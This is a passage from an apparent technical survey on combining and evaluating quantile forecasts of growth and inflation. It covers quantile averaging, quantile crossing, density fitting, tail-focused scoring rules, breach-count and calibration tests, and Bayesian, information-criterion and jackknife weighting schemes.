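The quantile loss is a convex function of the forecast, so at every level τ the loss of the averaged quantile is no greater than the weighted average of the models' losses, whatever the outcome. The pool has the same guarantee for the CRPS, which covers all levels together, but not for each level separately. In the growth example, if the outcome is 10, the pool's loss at the 5% level is 0.56, while the models' average loss is 0.48.

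When each model supplies only a few quantiles, averaging quantiles is also much less work, because averaging probabilities requires full distributions. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* shows that, under certain conditions, the two methods give the same distribution if the forecaster takes medians instead of means. Taylor and Meng state this result for an odd number of models. An ordinary median, however, does not use the model weights.

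### How weights can make quantiles cross

The averaging step can also cause quantile crossing, but not if the forecaster uses the same non-negative weights at every level. Take two levels τ₁ < τ₂ and suppose that no model's own quantiles cross. Then

Q(τ₂) − Q(τ₁) = Σ wₙ[Qₙ(τ₂) − Qₙ(τ₁)],

and every term on the right is zero or positive, so the combined quantiles are in the right order too. Both conditions matter. With weights of 1.5 and −0.5, and gaps between the two quantiles of 1 and 4, the combined gap is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5.

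When the weights differ across quantile levels, the combined quantiles can cross even if neither model's own quantiles do. Suppose model C's 10% and 25% quantiles for growth are −1 and −0.5, while model D's are −3 and −2. If C has the better record at the 10% level and D at the 25% level, a forecaster might give C full weight at the first and D full weight at the second. The combined quantiles are then −1 and −2, which imply a 10% chance of growth below −1 and a 25% chance of growth below −2. This is impossible, because any growth rate below −2 is also below −1. Less extreme weights can also cause crossing. If C gets 80% of the weight at the 10% level and 30% at the 25% level, the combined quantiles are −1.40 and −1.55.

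Weights change this sharply between levels in practice. Aastveit, ter Ellen and Mantoan (2024), in *Quantile combination*, forecast US GDP growth with nine quantile regressions, each using a different predictor. At each quantile level, they gave more weight to the models with lower past quantile losses at that level. For one-quarter-ahead forecasts at the end of 2019, the model with housing permits had a weight of 8% at the 10% quantile and 31% at the 25% quantile. The model with residential investment had a weight of 10% at the median, 52% at the 75% quantile and 14% at the 90% quantile.

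Aastveit and colleagues sorted each model's quantiles before combining them, but the combined quantiles can still cross, as with models C and D. Their last step prevents this by fitting a smooth distribution to the combined quantiles. Their forecasts were far more accurate than those from three linear pools. But the pools combined linear models rather than quantile regressions, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from averaging quantiles or from using separate weights at each level.

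### Sorting and joint constraints

The simplest repair is to sort the combined quantiles. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon studied this in 2010 and showed that sorting never moves an estimated quantile curve further from the true one overall. There is a similar result for the quantile loss. If the forecast at level τ₁ is a, the forecast at the higher level τ₂ is b, and a is greater than b, swapping them changes the sum of the two losses by

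−(τ₂ − τ₁)(a − b).

This expression does not depend on the outcome, so sorting lowers the total loss whatever happens. For the forecasts of −1 and −2, the reduction is 0.15 × 1 = 0.15.

When sorting swaps two forecasts, the weights estimated for a quantile level no longer describe the forecast reported at that level. Here the 10% forecast becomes −2, which came from the model with the best record at the 25% level. The loss at one of the two levels can also rise even though the total falls. If growth turns out at zero, the loss at the 10% level doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, which matters to someone who only wanted the 10% quantile. Sorting also doesn't address the cause of frequent crossing, which is a sign that the weights are noisy or that the models disagree a lot.

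A forecaster can instead choose the levels jointly, under a constraint that keeps them in order. One way is to combine forecasts of a starting quantile, then combine forecasts of the gaps above or below it with non-negative weights. Taylor and Wang (2025), in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, do this in some of their methods for stock returns. They combine forecasts of value-at-risk, here the 2.5% quantile of the return, and separately combine forecasts of the gap between it and expected shortfall, the average return on days below the value-at-risk. This keeps expected shortfall below value-at-risk, as its definition requires.

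Applied to growth, this can put the combined forecast outside the range of the models' forecasts, in which case the guarantee about the average loss no longer holds. If the 10% quantile comes from model C and is −1, and the gap comes from model D and is 1, the combined 25% quantile is 0, although the models' own 25% quantiles are −0.5 and −2. An error in the starting quantile also carries over to every other level. The strictest constraint is to use the same weights at every level. This rules out crossing and keeps the guarantee, but prevents favouring different models in different tails.

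### Turning quantiles into a density

Fitting a smooth distribution removes crossing and fills in the probabilities between and beyond the chosen levels. Work on growth risk usually uses the skewed t-distribution, whose four parameters set its location, scale, asymmetry and tail fatness. The forecaster picks the parameters that minimise the squared distance between the distribution's quantiles and the forecast quantiles. Adrian and colleagues popularised this approach in 2019 by matching the 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles of US growth. Aastveit and colleagues match the 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% quantiles, and they combine the forecasts before fitting so that they make the approximation only once.

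With only four parameters, the fitted density cannot reproduce every shape. It has a single peak even when the forecasts imply two, as they do in the pool of models A and B. Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2023), in *Constructing Density Forecasts from Quantile Regressions*, tested a less restrictive method that sorts the quantiles, spreads the probability evenly between neighbouring ones, and attaches a normal tail at each end. They simulated data from five known distributions and measured the average loss in log score from using the estimated density instead of the true one.

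With 100 observations and a single-peaked distribution, the skewed t and the interpolation were about equally good, with losses of 0.02 to 0.03. For a distribution with two peaks, the skewed t had a loss of 0.30 and the interpolation 0.03. More data didn't help the skewed t, whose loss was 0.31 with 1,000 observations. The interpolation worked best with an intermediate number of quantile levels, such as 19. Four levels were too few to trace the distribution's shape, and 99 went so far into the tails that the estimates became noisy.

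The method used to turn quantiles into a density affects the economic interpretation of the forecasts. With the same quantile regressions for US growth, the skewed t produces a density with a long lower tail in recessions, while interpolation produces one with several peaks. Mitchell and colleagues found that the interpolated densities were as accurate as the skewed-t ones or slightly better, so forecast accuracy alone gives only weak grounds for preferring either interpretation.

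Interpolation can create false peaks in the density. The density between two neighbouring quantiles is the difference in their levels divided by the gap between them, so if the 10% and 15% quantiles are only 0.02 apart, the density there is 0.05/0.02 = 2.5. Quantiles that crossed before sorting may well end up this close together and produce a meaningless spike. In the simulations, false peaks became rare above 50 observations, but those regressions had only an intercept, with no predictors or combination weights to add noise.

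The attached tails also depend on very little information. Suppose the 5% and 10% quantiles of growth are −2 and −1. The normal tail through these two points puts the 1% quantile at −3.9. If the 10% quantile is −1.2 instead, the 1% quantile rises to −3.5, even though the forecast at the 10% level is more pessimistic. Mitchell and colleagues tried other tail shapes and found little effect on their forecasts of US growth. For a probability as small as 1%, though, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed tail, whichever method the forecaster uses.

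## How tail forecasts are scored and tested

Forecasters never observe the true 5% quantile of inflation. They see only one outcome per quarter, so they have to judge quantile forecasts against a series of outcomes. Scores measure how accurate the forecasts were. Absolute tests check whether one set of forecasts is consistent with the outcomes, and comparative tests check whether one set beat another by more than chance would explain. All three depend on the number of tail events in the sample, which is small in macroeconomic data.

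### Average quantile loss

The usual score for a single quantile is the quantile loss averaged over the evaluation period. The expected loss is lowest at the true quantile, so forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting something other than their actual estimate. Statisticians call a score with this property consistent.

A poor quantile forecast can still have perfect coverage. Suppose growth is always close to 2%, and a forecaster announces a 5% quantile of −100% in nineteen quarters and +100% in the twentieth. Growth falls below the forecast in 5% of quarters, so coverage is perfect. But the average quantile loss is 9.5, compared with 0.2 for a forecaster who announces −2% every quarter.

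Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle (2023), in *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality*, note that the expected loss depends only on how well calibrated the forecasts are and how much information they contain. Forecasts of the 5% quantile of growth are calibrated if growth falls below a forecast of, say, −1% in 5% of the quarters when that forecast is made. A forecaster who reports the long-run 5% quantile every quarter may be well calibrated and still have a high loss, because the forecast is the same whether the risk of a downturn is high or low.

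Most papers report the average loss as a ratio to a benchmark's loss, and in the tails even a large error changes this ratio only slightly. If outcomes are standard normal, the true 5% quantile is −1.64 and its expected loss is 0.103. A forecaster who reports −1.28, the 10% quantile, will have twice as many breaches as intended, but the expected loss will be only 8% higher, at 0.111.

### Weighting the CRPS towards one tail

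Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, added a weight v(τ) to the quantile losses that make up the CRPS, so that the score becomes

2 ∫ v(τ) ρ(y − Q(τ)) dτ,

where Q(τ) is the forecast quantile and the integral runs from 0 to 1. A constant weight of one gives the ordinary CRPS. The weight (1 − τ)² emphasises the left tail and τ² the right tail. The score remains proper, which means that the true distribution has the best expected score, because the true quantile minimises the expected loss at every level and a non-negative weight cannot change that.

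In practice, forecasters replace the integral with a sum over a grid of levels. Carriero and colleagues use nine levels from 0.10 to 0.90, while Kobayashi and colleagues use nineteen from 0.05 to 0.95. The choice matters to anyone interested in the 5% quantile, which the coarser grid leaves out.

The left-tail version is also less focused on the tail than its name suggests, because quantile losses are larger in the middle of the distribution, which offsets part of the weighting. For a perfect forecast of a standard normal outcome on the nine-level grid, the 10% quantile contributes only 17% of the left-tail score, while the median and the levels above it together contribute 25%. A model can therefore improve its left-tail CRPS by forecasting the median better, so the quantile loss at the 5% or 10% level is worth checking separately.

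### Why weighting the log score fails

The log score is the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. It is proper, but it penalizes surprises heavily. Under a normal forecast, an outcome eight standard deviations from the mean scores 32 points lower than an outcome at the mean, while the quantile loss grows only in proportion to the miss. Wu and Griffin use the CRPS alongside the log score partly because it is less sensitive to the tails. With quantile regressions, the log score also partly measures how the forecaster filled in the gaps between the quantiles, because it needs a density.

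Amisano and Giacomini proposed in 2007 to multiply the log score by a weight to focus it on a tail. Suppose the weight is one when output shrinks and zero otherwise, and the true probability that output shrinks is 10%. A forecaster who multiplies the density over negative growth rates by five forecasts a 50% chance of shrinking output. This raises the score by log 5, or 1.61, whenever output shrinks. In all other quarters the weight is zero, so the exaggeration has no effect on the score. Forecasters can therefore improve their weighted score by overstating the probability that output will shrink.

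Diks and colleagues fixed this in 2011 with the censored likelihood score. If the outcome falls in the region of interest, the score is the log density, as before. If it falls outside, the score is the log of the probability the forecast gave to all outcomes outside the region. The exaggerating forecaster still gains 1.61 in one quarter out of ten, but loses log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, in each of the other nine, for an average net loss of 0.37 per quarter.

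An alternative, the conditional score, divides the density in the tail by the forecast probability of the tail, so it scores only the density's shape there. The honest and the exaggerating forecaster get the same conditional score because the factor of five cancels. In *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025) extend censoring to other proper scores, including the CRPS. They prove that a likelihood-ratio test based on censoring is the most powerful way to choose between two given densities in the region of interest. They also find that censored scores usually separated competing models better in their applications, which include inflation.

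### Scoring expected shortfall

Expected shortfall, the average outcome beyond the quantile, is harder to score because no score is consistent for it alone. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting noted in 2015 that it can be scored jointly with the quantile. Joint scoring works because expected shortfall equals the mean of the outcome minus 1/τ times the lowest attainable expected quantile loss. For a standard normal outcome and τ = 0.05, this is 0 − 0.103/0.05 = −2.06. The true quantile attains this lowest loss, so a shortfall forecast can be judged only if the quantile forecast is right.

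One joint score for a quantile forecast q and a negative shortfall forecast e is

z/e + log(−e), where z = q − max(q − y, 0)/τ,

and lower is better. When q is the true quantile, z averages out to the true expected shortfall, and for any other q its average is lower. Since e is negative, a lower z raises the score, so the best q is the true quantile. Given that q, the best e is the average of z.

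With q = −2%, e = −3% and τ = 0.05, growth of 2% gives z = −2 and a score of 1.8. Growth of −4% gives z = −42 and a score of 15.1. Almost all the score's information about the shortfall forecast comes from the breaches and their sizes, and 25 years of quarterly data contain about five breaches at this level. The formula also requires a negative shortfall, which suits growth better than inflation because the average of the lowest inflation outcomes can be positive. The forecaster then needs another score from the same family.

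### Counting breaches

If the forecasts are correct, each outcome falls below the 5% quantile with probability 5%, whatever happened before. Kupiec's test of 1995 checks only the overall frequency. For n breaches in T quarters the statistic is

2[n log(n/(Tτ)) + (T − n) log((T − n)/(T(1 − τ)))],

which is twice the gap between the log likelihood at the observed breach rate and the log likelihood at τ. If the forecasts are correct and T is large, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so a higher value counts as a rejection.

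Suppose a forecaster has 80 quarters of forecasts at τ = 0.05 and counts 8 breaches, twice the expected 4. The statistic is

2[8 log 2 + 72 log(72/76)] = 2[5.55 − 3.89] = 3.3.

This is below 3.84, so the forecasts pass, as they would with any number of breaches from 1 to 8. Inverting the test shows that 8 breaches are compatible with any true breach probability between 4.7% and 17.8%. If the true probability is 10%, the test will detect the error only 41% of the time, so a forecaster whose "one in twenty" events happen one time in ten will usually pass. With 16 breaches in 160 quarters, the statistic would be 6.6, a clear rejection, but collecting that many quarterly forecasts takes forty years.

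### Testing when the breaches come

Kupiec's test ignores timing, so four breaches in 80 quarters give a statistic of zero at τ = 0.05 even if all four occur in 2008. Christoffersen's 1998 conditional coverage test also checks timing. *2T-POT Hawkes model for left- and right-tail conditional quantile forecasts* (2022) describes the procedure. The forecaster estimates the probability of a breach separately for quarters that follow a breach and quarters that do not, then tests whether both probabilities equal τ. The 5% critical value is 5.99, from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom.

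If the four breaches are consecutive, the estimated probability of a breach is 3/4 after a breach and 1/75 otherwise, and the test statistic is 16.5. The test decisively rejects the forecasts, even though their coverage is perfect. However, the test checks only whether a breach depends on a breach one period earlier, not on older breaches or other information.

Engle and Manganelli's dynamic quantile test of 2004 is more general. The forecaster regresses a variable, equal to 1 − τ in a breach and −τ otherwise, on a constant, its own past values and the current quantile forecast. If the forecasts are correct, nothing known beforehand should predict a breach, so all the coefficients should be zero. With four lags, there are six coefficients and the critical value is 12.59.

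The dynamic quantile test can find failures that Christoffersen's test misses. In *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026), a model's 1% quantiles for 572 days of stock returns passed Christoffersen's test with a p-value of 0.137 but failed the dynamic quantile test with a p-value of 0.017. However, both tests take their critical values from large-sample theory, and only about six breaches were expected. With 80 quarters of forecasts at τ = 0.05, the dynamic quantile test would require estimating six coefficients from about four breaches.

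Fosten and colleagues instead run a quantile regression of the outcome itself on the forecast, at the same τ. If the forecasts are calibrated, the intercept is zero and the slope is one. A slope below one means the forecasts move too much. For example, suppose a model's 5% quantile forecasts are −1% in calm periods and −5% in crises, while the true quantiles are −2% and −4%. The regression has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −1.5. The errors have opposite signs and can partly cancel in the overall breach count, but both can be detected with the regression. Fosten and colleagues found this pattern in standard volatility forecasts for US stock returns, which understated risk in calm periods and overstated it in turbulent ones.

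The test covers all quantile levels and forecast horizons together, so a forecaster cannot pick the combination that looks best. The macroeconomic application uses monthly US data and simple quantile regressions on the latest value of the series and an index of financial conditions. The forecasts cover 216 months up to the end of 2019, horizons of one to twelve months, and the 10%, 25% and 50% quantiles. The test gave p-values of 0.22 for industrial production, 0.31 for employment, 0.10 for consumer prices and below 0.001 for core consumption prices, which exclude food and energy.

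The rejection for core prices is strong, but it does not necessarily mean the model has the wrong form. The theory behind the test does not account for error in estimating the coefficients, which is reasonable only if the estimation sample is much longer than the evaluation sample, and here both had 216 months.

### The probability integral transform

The tests above examine one or a few quantile levels, while the probability integral transform (PIT) covers the whole distribution. The PIT is the forecast probability, u = F(y), of a value at or below the actual outcome. If the forecast probability of inflation at or below 2% is 30%, and inflation turns out to be 2%, the PIT is 0.30. Over many correct forecasts, the PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1.

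A PIT falls below 0.05 when the outcome breaches the 5% quantile, so a coverage test checks the PITs at a single point. A histogram shows their whole distribution. It has a U shape if the forecasts are too narrow, because too many outcomes land in the tails, and a hump in the middle if they are too wide. A tilt to one side indicates bias. When a model supplies only a few quantiles, the forecaster can count the outcomes that fall between neighbouring quantiles and compare the counts with the expected numbers.

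Wu and Griffin use several formal tests because each is sensitive to different errors. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the observed distribution of PITs and the uniform distribution, and the Anderson–Darling test gives more weight to gaps near 0 and 1. For one-step forecasts, the PITs should also be independent over time, which the Ljung–Box test checks through their autocorrelations. Independence matters because inflation is persistent, so a forecaster who issues its long-run distribution every quarter can get a flat histogram even though the PITs stay low for years and then high for years.

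Probability integral transform (PIT) tests use every quarter, so they have more data than a tail-coverage test. But a rejection may come entirely from the centre of the distribution, and a forecast with a bad 5% quantile may pass because the rest of the distribution is well calibrated.

### Comparing two forecasts

Most papers on forecast combination examine whether one method beats another. In the Diebold–Mariano test, the forecaster computes the difference between the two methods' losses in each quarter, averages the differences and divides by the standard error of the average. A result above about 2 or below about −2 counts as evidence that the methods differ. The test works with any of the scores above.

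A test of equal average loss needs a lot of data in the tails. If one forecaster reports −1.28 when the true 5% quantile is −1.64 and another reports the truth, their losses differ by an average of 0.008 per quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.088. The expected test statistic is only about 0.8 after 80 quarters and reaches 1.96 after about 440 quarters, or 110 years. Competing averages of the same component models usually differ less than these two forecasters, one of whom is badly wrong.

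Giacomini and White's 2006 test compares forecasting methods as people actually use them, including the errors in their estimated coefficients, so a large model can forecast worse than a small one even if the large model is closer to the truth. A conditional form of the test checks whether information available at the time, such as the state of credit markets, could have predicted which method would do better, which is close to the idea behind time-varying weights. The theory suits coefficients estimated from a moving window of fixed length, and Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2023), in *Out-of-sample tests for conditional quantile coverage an application to Growth-at-Risk*, cite later work showing that its conditions are restrictive.

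Neither test shows whether a combination would help. If two models have the same average loss, their errors may be identical or may offset each other. Giacomini and Komunjer addressed this in 2005 with an encompassing test for quantile forecasts. The forecaster estimates the weights θ₁ and θ₂ for which

θ₁q₁ + θ₂q₂

is the best quantile forecast given what was known at the time, where q₁ and q₂ are the two models' forecasts. If θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, the first model encompasses the second, which means that the second adds nothing. If the data reject this and also reject the reverse case, both models contain useful information and a combination should do better than either. If the data reject neither, they cannot tell the two models apart, which is a common result when the forecasts are highly correlated.

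### A coverage test for growth-at-risk

Corradi and colleagues built a test to compare forecasts of growth-at-risk, the lower quantile of future output growth. They argue that forecasts should be judged by coverage because policymakers define growth-at-risk by its probability. To avoid rewarding uninformative forecasts, they estimate the probability that growth falls below each forecast, given the predictors in both models. The coverage error is the difference between this probability and τ, and the better model has the smaller average squared coverage error.

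They also measured how often the test detects a real difference. In their simulations, the outcome depends on one predictor, which the rival model uses. The benchmark uses an irrelevant predictor. The table gives the percentage of samples in which the test detected the difference at the 10% significance level.

| Forecasts evaluated | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.20 | τ = 0.30 | All three levels together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
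| 120 | 10% | 27% | 54% | 59% |
| 240 | 28% | 75% | 97% | 98% |
| 480 | 65% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With 120 forecasts, or thirty years of quarterly data, the test at τ = 0.10 has little power. It detected the useless benchmark in 10% of samples, compared with a false-alarm rate of about 6% at the same sample size. Testing three quantile levels together raised the detection rate to 59%, but most of the extra information comes from the 20% and 30% quantiles, which describe outcomes milder than a crisis.

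Corradi and colleagues then compared US models from the early 1990s to early 2023. The benchmark uses past growth and the Chicago Fed's index of financial conditions, and a rival replaces the index with stock-market volatility. For quarterly GDP, with 120 forecasts, no rival beat the benchmark. For monthly industrial production, with 360 forecasts, the volatility model did better than the benchmark one quarter ahead when they tested the three levels together, with a p-value of 0.05. They found no evidence of a difference one year ahead.

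They suggest that the larger sample explains the different results, and the simulations support this. The explanation is still a guess, because industrial production is more volatile than GDP and may respond differently to financial conditions. The failure to beat the benchmark for GDP is still weak evidence for the benchmark, since the test would probably have missed a better model.

### Overlapping horizons

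Forecasters often predict average growth over the next four quarters and repeat the forecast every quarter. One very weak quarter then affects four successive outcomes and can cause four breaches in a row. This happens even with perfect forecasts, so Christoffersen's test would wrongly reject them. Kupiec's test is also unreliable here because it treats the four breaches as independent. Using only one forecast per year removes the overlap, but 80 quarters then yield only 20 outcomes, with one expected breach at the 5% level.

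Corradi and colleagues avoid most of the dependence between overlapping forecasts by forecasting growth in a single future quarter. Fosten and colleagues allow for the dependence by computing critical values from random blocks of consecutive months. In comparative tests, forecasters usually adjust the standard error for correlation between nearby quarters. Wu and Griffin's rule for one-step forecasts would include three lags for a sample of 80, but twelve-quarter forecasts overlap with those made up to eleven quarters earlier. Estimating eleven correlations from 80 observations is unreliable. In the comparison by Carriero and colleagues, the gains from shrinkage mostly grew with the forecast horizon, but outside the GDP models with many predictors, statistically significant gains were generally rarer at longer horizons.

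### Data revisions

Statistical offices revise GDP for years after the first release. If a forecast quantile was −0.5% and growth is revised from −0.6% to −0.3%, the breach disappears. With so few breaches, one revision can change a test's result. In the example of 80 quarters, the forecast passes Kupiec's test with 8 breaches but fails with 9.

Revisions affect the predictors as well. Fosten et al. and Corradi et al. forecast earlier years using data downloaded in 2022 and 2023, which included revisions that nobody had at the time of the forecasts. The Chicago Fed also re-estimates the history of its financial conditions index as new data arrive. Forecasts made with revised data may look better than those a central bank could have made at the time, though comparisons between models are less affected if all the models use the same data.

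### One crisis in the average

US output fell at an annual rate of around 30% in the second quarter of 2020. For a 5% quantile forecast of −2%, the quantile loss in that quarter is 0.95 × 28 = 26.6. In an ordinary quarter with growth of 2.5%, it is 0.05 × 4.5 = 0.225. That single quarter therefore adds as much loss as 118 ordinary quarters, or nearly thirty years, and a model can have the lowest average loss over the whole sample because its quantile forecast happened to be lower in that quarter.

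Carriero and colleagues end their main evaluation in 2019, at least partly for this reason. Kobayashi and colleagues include the pandemic in their growth forecasts for 18 countries, and their plots of cumulative scores show the relative performance of the methods shifting abruptly in 2020. Their evaluation for US inflation avoids the pandemic but covers only the 23 quarters from the second quarter of 2014 to the end of 2019. In a sample that short, only about one outcome would be expected to fall below a correct 5% quantile.

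Leaving out the crisis also has a drawback, because tail forecasts are supposed to be useful in a crisis. Reporting the scores with and without it at least shows how much the ranking depends on one event.

### Many models

If a researcher compares 160 models with a benchmark that is exactly as good as they are, about eight will appear different from it at the 5% significance level by chance. Combination methods increase the number of comparisons, because each choice of forgetting factor, discount factor or set of component models is in effect another method. If the researcher reports only the best-performing method, readers cannot know how many the researcher tried.

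For industrial production, Corradi and colleagues found a p-value of 0.05 when they tested only the benchmark and the volatility model, and 0.11 when they tested five models together. The volatility model's forecasts were the same in both tests, but the p-value rose because the second test had to allow for more competitors.

The model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011, is another way to compare many models. The researcher tests whether all the models are equally accurate, drops the worst one if the test rejects equal accuracy, and repeats until the test no longer rejects it. The remaining set contains the best model with a chosen probability, such as 90%. De Punder and colleagues found that censored scores typically produced smaller sets than other scores that focus on a region of the distribution. With only a few tail events, however, even a poor model may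 stay in the set because the test cannot distinguish it from the best.

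## Combinations with fixed weights

Time-varying weights are worth estimating only if they forecast better than simpler ones. The simplest scheme gives every model the same weight in every quarter. Other schemes estimate the weights but assume that the best weights never change. The forecaster either estimates them once and keeps them, or re-estimates them as data arrive, counting all past outcomes equally. Bayesian model averaging does the latter.

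### Bayesian averaging at each quantile level

With 32 candidate predictors, nobody can estimate all four billion possible quantile regressions. Korobilis avoids this by attaching a switch γᵢ to each predictor, equal to one if the predictor is in the regression and zero if it is out. The prior for its coefficient at a given quantile level is

βᵢ ~ N(0, γᵢδᵢ²), with γᵢ = 1 with probability π.

When the switch is off, the prior variance is zero and so is the coefficient. The inclusion probability π has its own prior, so the data help determine how many predictors the regression needs. The data also help set the width δᵢ.

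With the errors in Kozumi and Kobayashi's form, which has a mixing variable for each period, a Gibbs sampler repeats these steps:

1. Draw the coefficients of the included predictors from a normal distribution, then draw the prior widths.
2. Take each predictor in turn and compare the likelihood of the data with the predictor in the regression (L₁) and without it (L₀). Turn the switch on with probability πL₁/(πL₁ + (1 − π)L₀).
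3. Update π from the number of switches that are on, and draw new mixing variables.

Suppose π is 0.2 and the data are ten times as likely with the oil price in the regression as without it. The sampler then includes the oil price with probability 2/(2 + 0.8), or 71%.

Each round draws one set of predictors and their coefficients, which give one forecast. Korobilis discards the first 5,000 rounds and keeps 20,000. Sets of predictors that explain the data well appear in many rounds, so a plain average of the forecasts weights each model by roughly its posterior probability. The kept rounds include at most 20,000 of the four billion models, so the method relies on the sampler finding those with high posterior probability.

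Korobilis runs the sampler separately at 91 quantile levels, from 5% to 95%, so the model probabilities at the 10% level have no connection with those at the 90% level. For forecasts one month ahead, only four predictors had an inclusion probability above one half in the mean regression or at any of the five quantile levels he reports: the federal funds rate, a one-month deposit rate, the oil price and expected inflation. Three of the four had a probability above one half at the 25% quantile, and only one did at the median. The list for twelve months ahead included the unemployment rate and the mortgage rate but not the oil price.

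### US inflation

Korobilis forecast monthly US consumer price inflation from 1992 to 2013. The table gives the average density at the actual outcome (higher is better).

| Model | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean regression, two lags of inflation | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.118 | 0.116 |
| Mean regression, Bayesian average | 0.126 | 0.123 | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Quantile regression, two lags of inflation | 0.124 | 0.120 | 0.118 | 0.116 |
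| Quantile regression, Bayesian average | 0.143 | 0.138 | 0.136 | 0.132 |

With only two lags of inflation as predictors, quantile regression performed about as well as mean regression. Averaging raised the one-month-ahead score of the mean regression by 4% and that of the quantile regression by 15%. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging separately at each quantile level.

However, this score is the density rather than its logarithm, so it is not proper and rewards forecasts that are too narrow. If outcomes are standard normal, the true distribution scores 0.28 on average and a normal forecast with half the correct standard deviation scores 0.36, so overconfidence alone could produce a gain of 15%.

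In the published version of the study, *Quantile regression forecasts of inflation under model uncertainty*, Korobilis (2017) switched to real-time quarterly data, meaning the figures available to forecasters at the time. The averaged quantile regressions gave better calibrated densities than Bayesian averaging of mean regressions, and they compared well with popular nonlinear models of US inflation. Densities that were much too narrow would have been badly calibrated, so overconfidence is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

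### Weights from information criteria

A forecaster can also compute weights by formula, without simulation. *Forecasting using Bayesian and information theoretic model averaging*, a Bank of England paper that applies the approach to UK inflation, credits the idea to Akaike. For a quantile regression with k coefficients and an average in-sample quantile loss of L over T quarters, Akaike's information criterion is

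AIC = 2T log L + 2k,

and the model's weight is proportional to exp(−AIC/2). The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k log T, which penalises large models more heavily.

These weights can be as extreme as posterior probabilities. If two models have the same number of coefficients and one has a 10% higher average loss over 54 quarters, the better model's weight is 1.1⁵⁴, or about 172, times the other's.

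Both criteria also judge each model on its own, although a mediocre model can still improve a combination if its errors offset those of the others. Lu and Su proposed two methods in 2015 that judge the combination instead. The first chooses non-negative weights that add up to one and minimise

Σₜ ρ(yₜ − Σₙ wₙqₙₜ) + [τ(1 − τ)/f] Σₙ wₙkₙ,

where qₙₜ is model n's fitted quantile, kₙ is its number of coefficients and f is the density of the errors at the quantile. The first term is the combination's total in-sample loss. The second corrects for overfitting. In large samples, each coefficient lowers the total in-sample loss by about τ(1 − τ)/(2f) merely by fitting noise, and raises the loss on an equal amount of new data by the same amount. The penalty is the sum of the two.

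This penalty is relatively larger in the tails. With normal errors and 54 quarters, the penalty for each coefficient is about 3% of the total loss at the median, 5% at the 10% quantile and 8% at the 5% quantile. A predictor therefore has to improve the fit more to be worth including in a tail model. The forecaster also has to estimate f, which is difficult where there are few observations.

### Leave-one-out weights

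Lu and Su's second method, jackknife model averaging, doesn't need f. The forecaster removes one quarter from the sample, estimates every model on the remaining quarters and predicts the quantile for the missing one. After doing this for each quarter in turn, the forecaster chooses the weights that minimise

(1/T) Σₜ ρ(yₜ − Σₙ wₙqₙₜ*),

where qₙₜ* is model n's prediction for quarter t from the sample without that quarter. A large model that fits noise will predict the missing quarters badly, so the method needs no separate penalty. Linear programming finds the weights. The cost is in the regressions: with 57 models and 54 quarters, there are about 3,100 at each quantile level, compared with 57 for the first method.

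In macroeconomic data, a model can often partly reconstruct the outcome of a left-out quarter from neighbouring quarters because annual growth rates overlap. This makes large models look better than they should. Leaving out a block of several quarters reduces the problem.

### UK growth and inflation

Phella (2020), in *Forecasting With Factor-Augmented Quantile Autoregressions*, compared these weights on UK data from 1991 to 2018. Phella forecast annual GDP growth and annual consumer price inflation one quarter ahead, at nine quantile levels from 10% to 90%. The five predictors were two lags of the variable being forecast, one lag of the other variable, and two factors that summarise 174 economic series. The 57 models covered every combination of at least two terms from these five predictors and an intercept. Phella estimated the weights on the first half of the sample and kept them fixed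 for the second half, so the forecasts for the financial crisis used weights estimated in the calm 1990s and early 2000s.

For growth, Lu and Su's two methods had the lowest quantile loss at most levels. They beat equal weights and the single model with all five predictors. For inflation, a quantile regression on one lag of inflation beat every average. That regression was one of the 57 models, so giving it all the weight would have done just as well, but none of the weighting methods matched it.

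The estimated weights for growth look noisy. Lu and Su's first method gave one two-term model 62% of the weight at the 30% quantile, 16% at the 40% quantile and 54% at the median. The dip has no obvious economic reason. At the median, the jackknife put 98% of the weight on the largest model, so it barely averaged the models. This may partly reflect the overlap between neighbouring annual growth rates.

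The AIC and BIC weights performed about as well as equal weights because they were nearly equal. For growth, they ranged from 1.0% to 2.2% per model, compared with 1.75% under equal weighting. This is surprising because such weights are usually much more uneven. The paper's printed formulas omit the factor T in front of the log loss, and if the calculations did too, the results are weak evidence about how the standard version performs.

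Phella did not test time-varying weights, partly because re-estimating them for so many models takes a lot of computation. Phella also cites Kascha and Ravazzolo, who found in 2010 that time-varying weights had no advantage over fixed ones for inflation densities.

### The Cleveland Fed comparison

In a study for the Cleveland Fed, Carriero and colleagues estimated a separate quantile regression for each indicator, with an intercept and a lag of the target variable. They then combined the forecasts in the simplest way, by averaging them with equal weights.

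The rule of thumb based on τT/k shows why this should help. In the earlier example with three coefficients, the ratio was already only 2.7. With 28 indicators, an intercept and a lag, as in their largest growth model, it falls to 0.27. Averaging 28 small regressions uses all the indicators while keeping the ratio in each regression at 2.7.

The alternatives were other forms of shrinkage. Ridge regression adds a penalty on squared coefficients to the quantile loss. Partial quantile regression compresses the indicators into one factor chosen to predict the quantile. A Minnesota prior, common in Bayesian forecasting, pulls the coefficients towards zero by an amount fixed in advance. The table gives quantile losses for forecasts from 1985 to 2019, relative to those of an ordinary quantile regression. For inflation and unemployment, that regression uses all the indicators. For growth, it uses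 only past growth and an index of financial conditions, while the other methods use all 28 indicators.

| Forecast | Equal-weight average | Ridge | One factor | Minnesota prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 5% quantile, 1 quarter ahead | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
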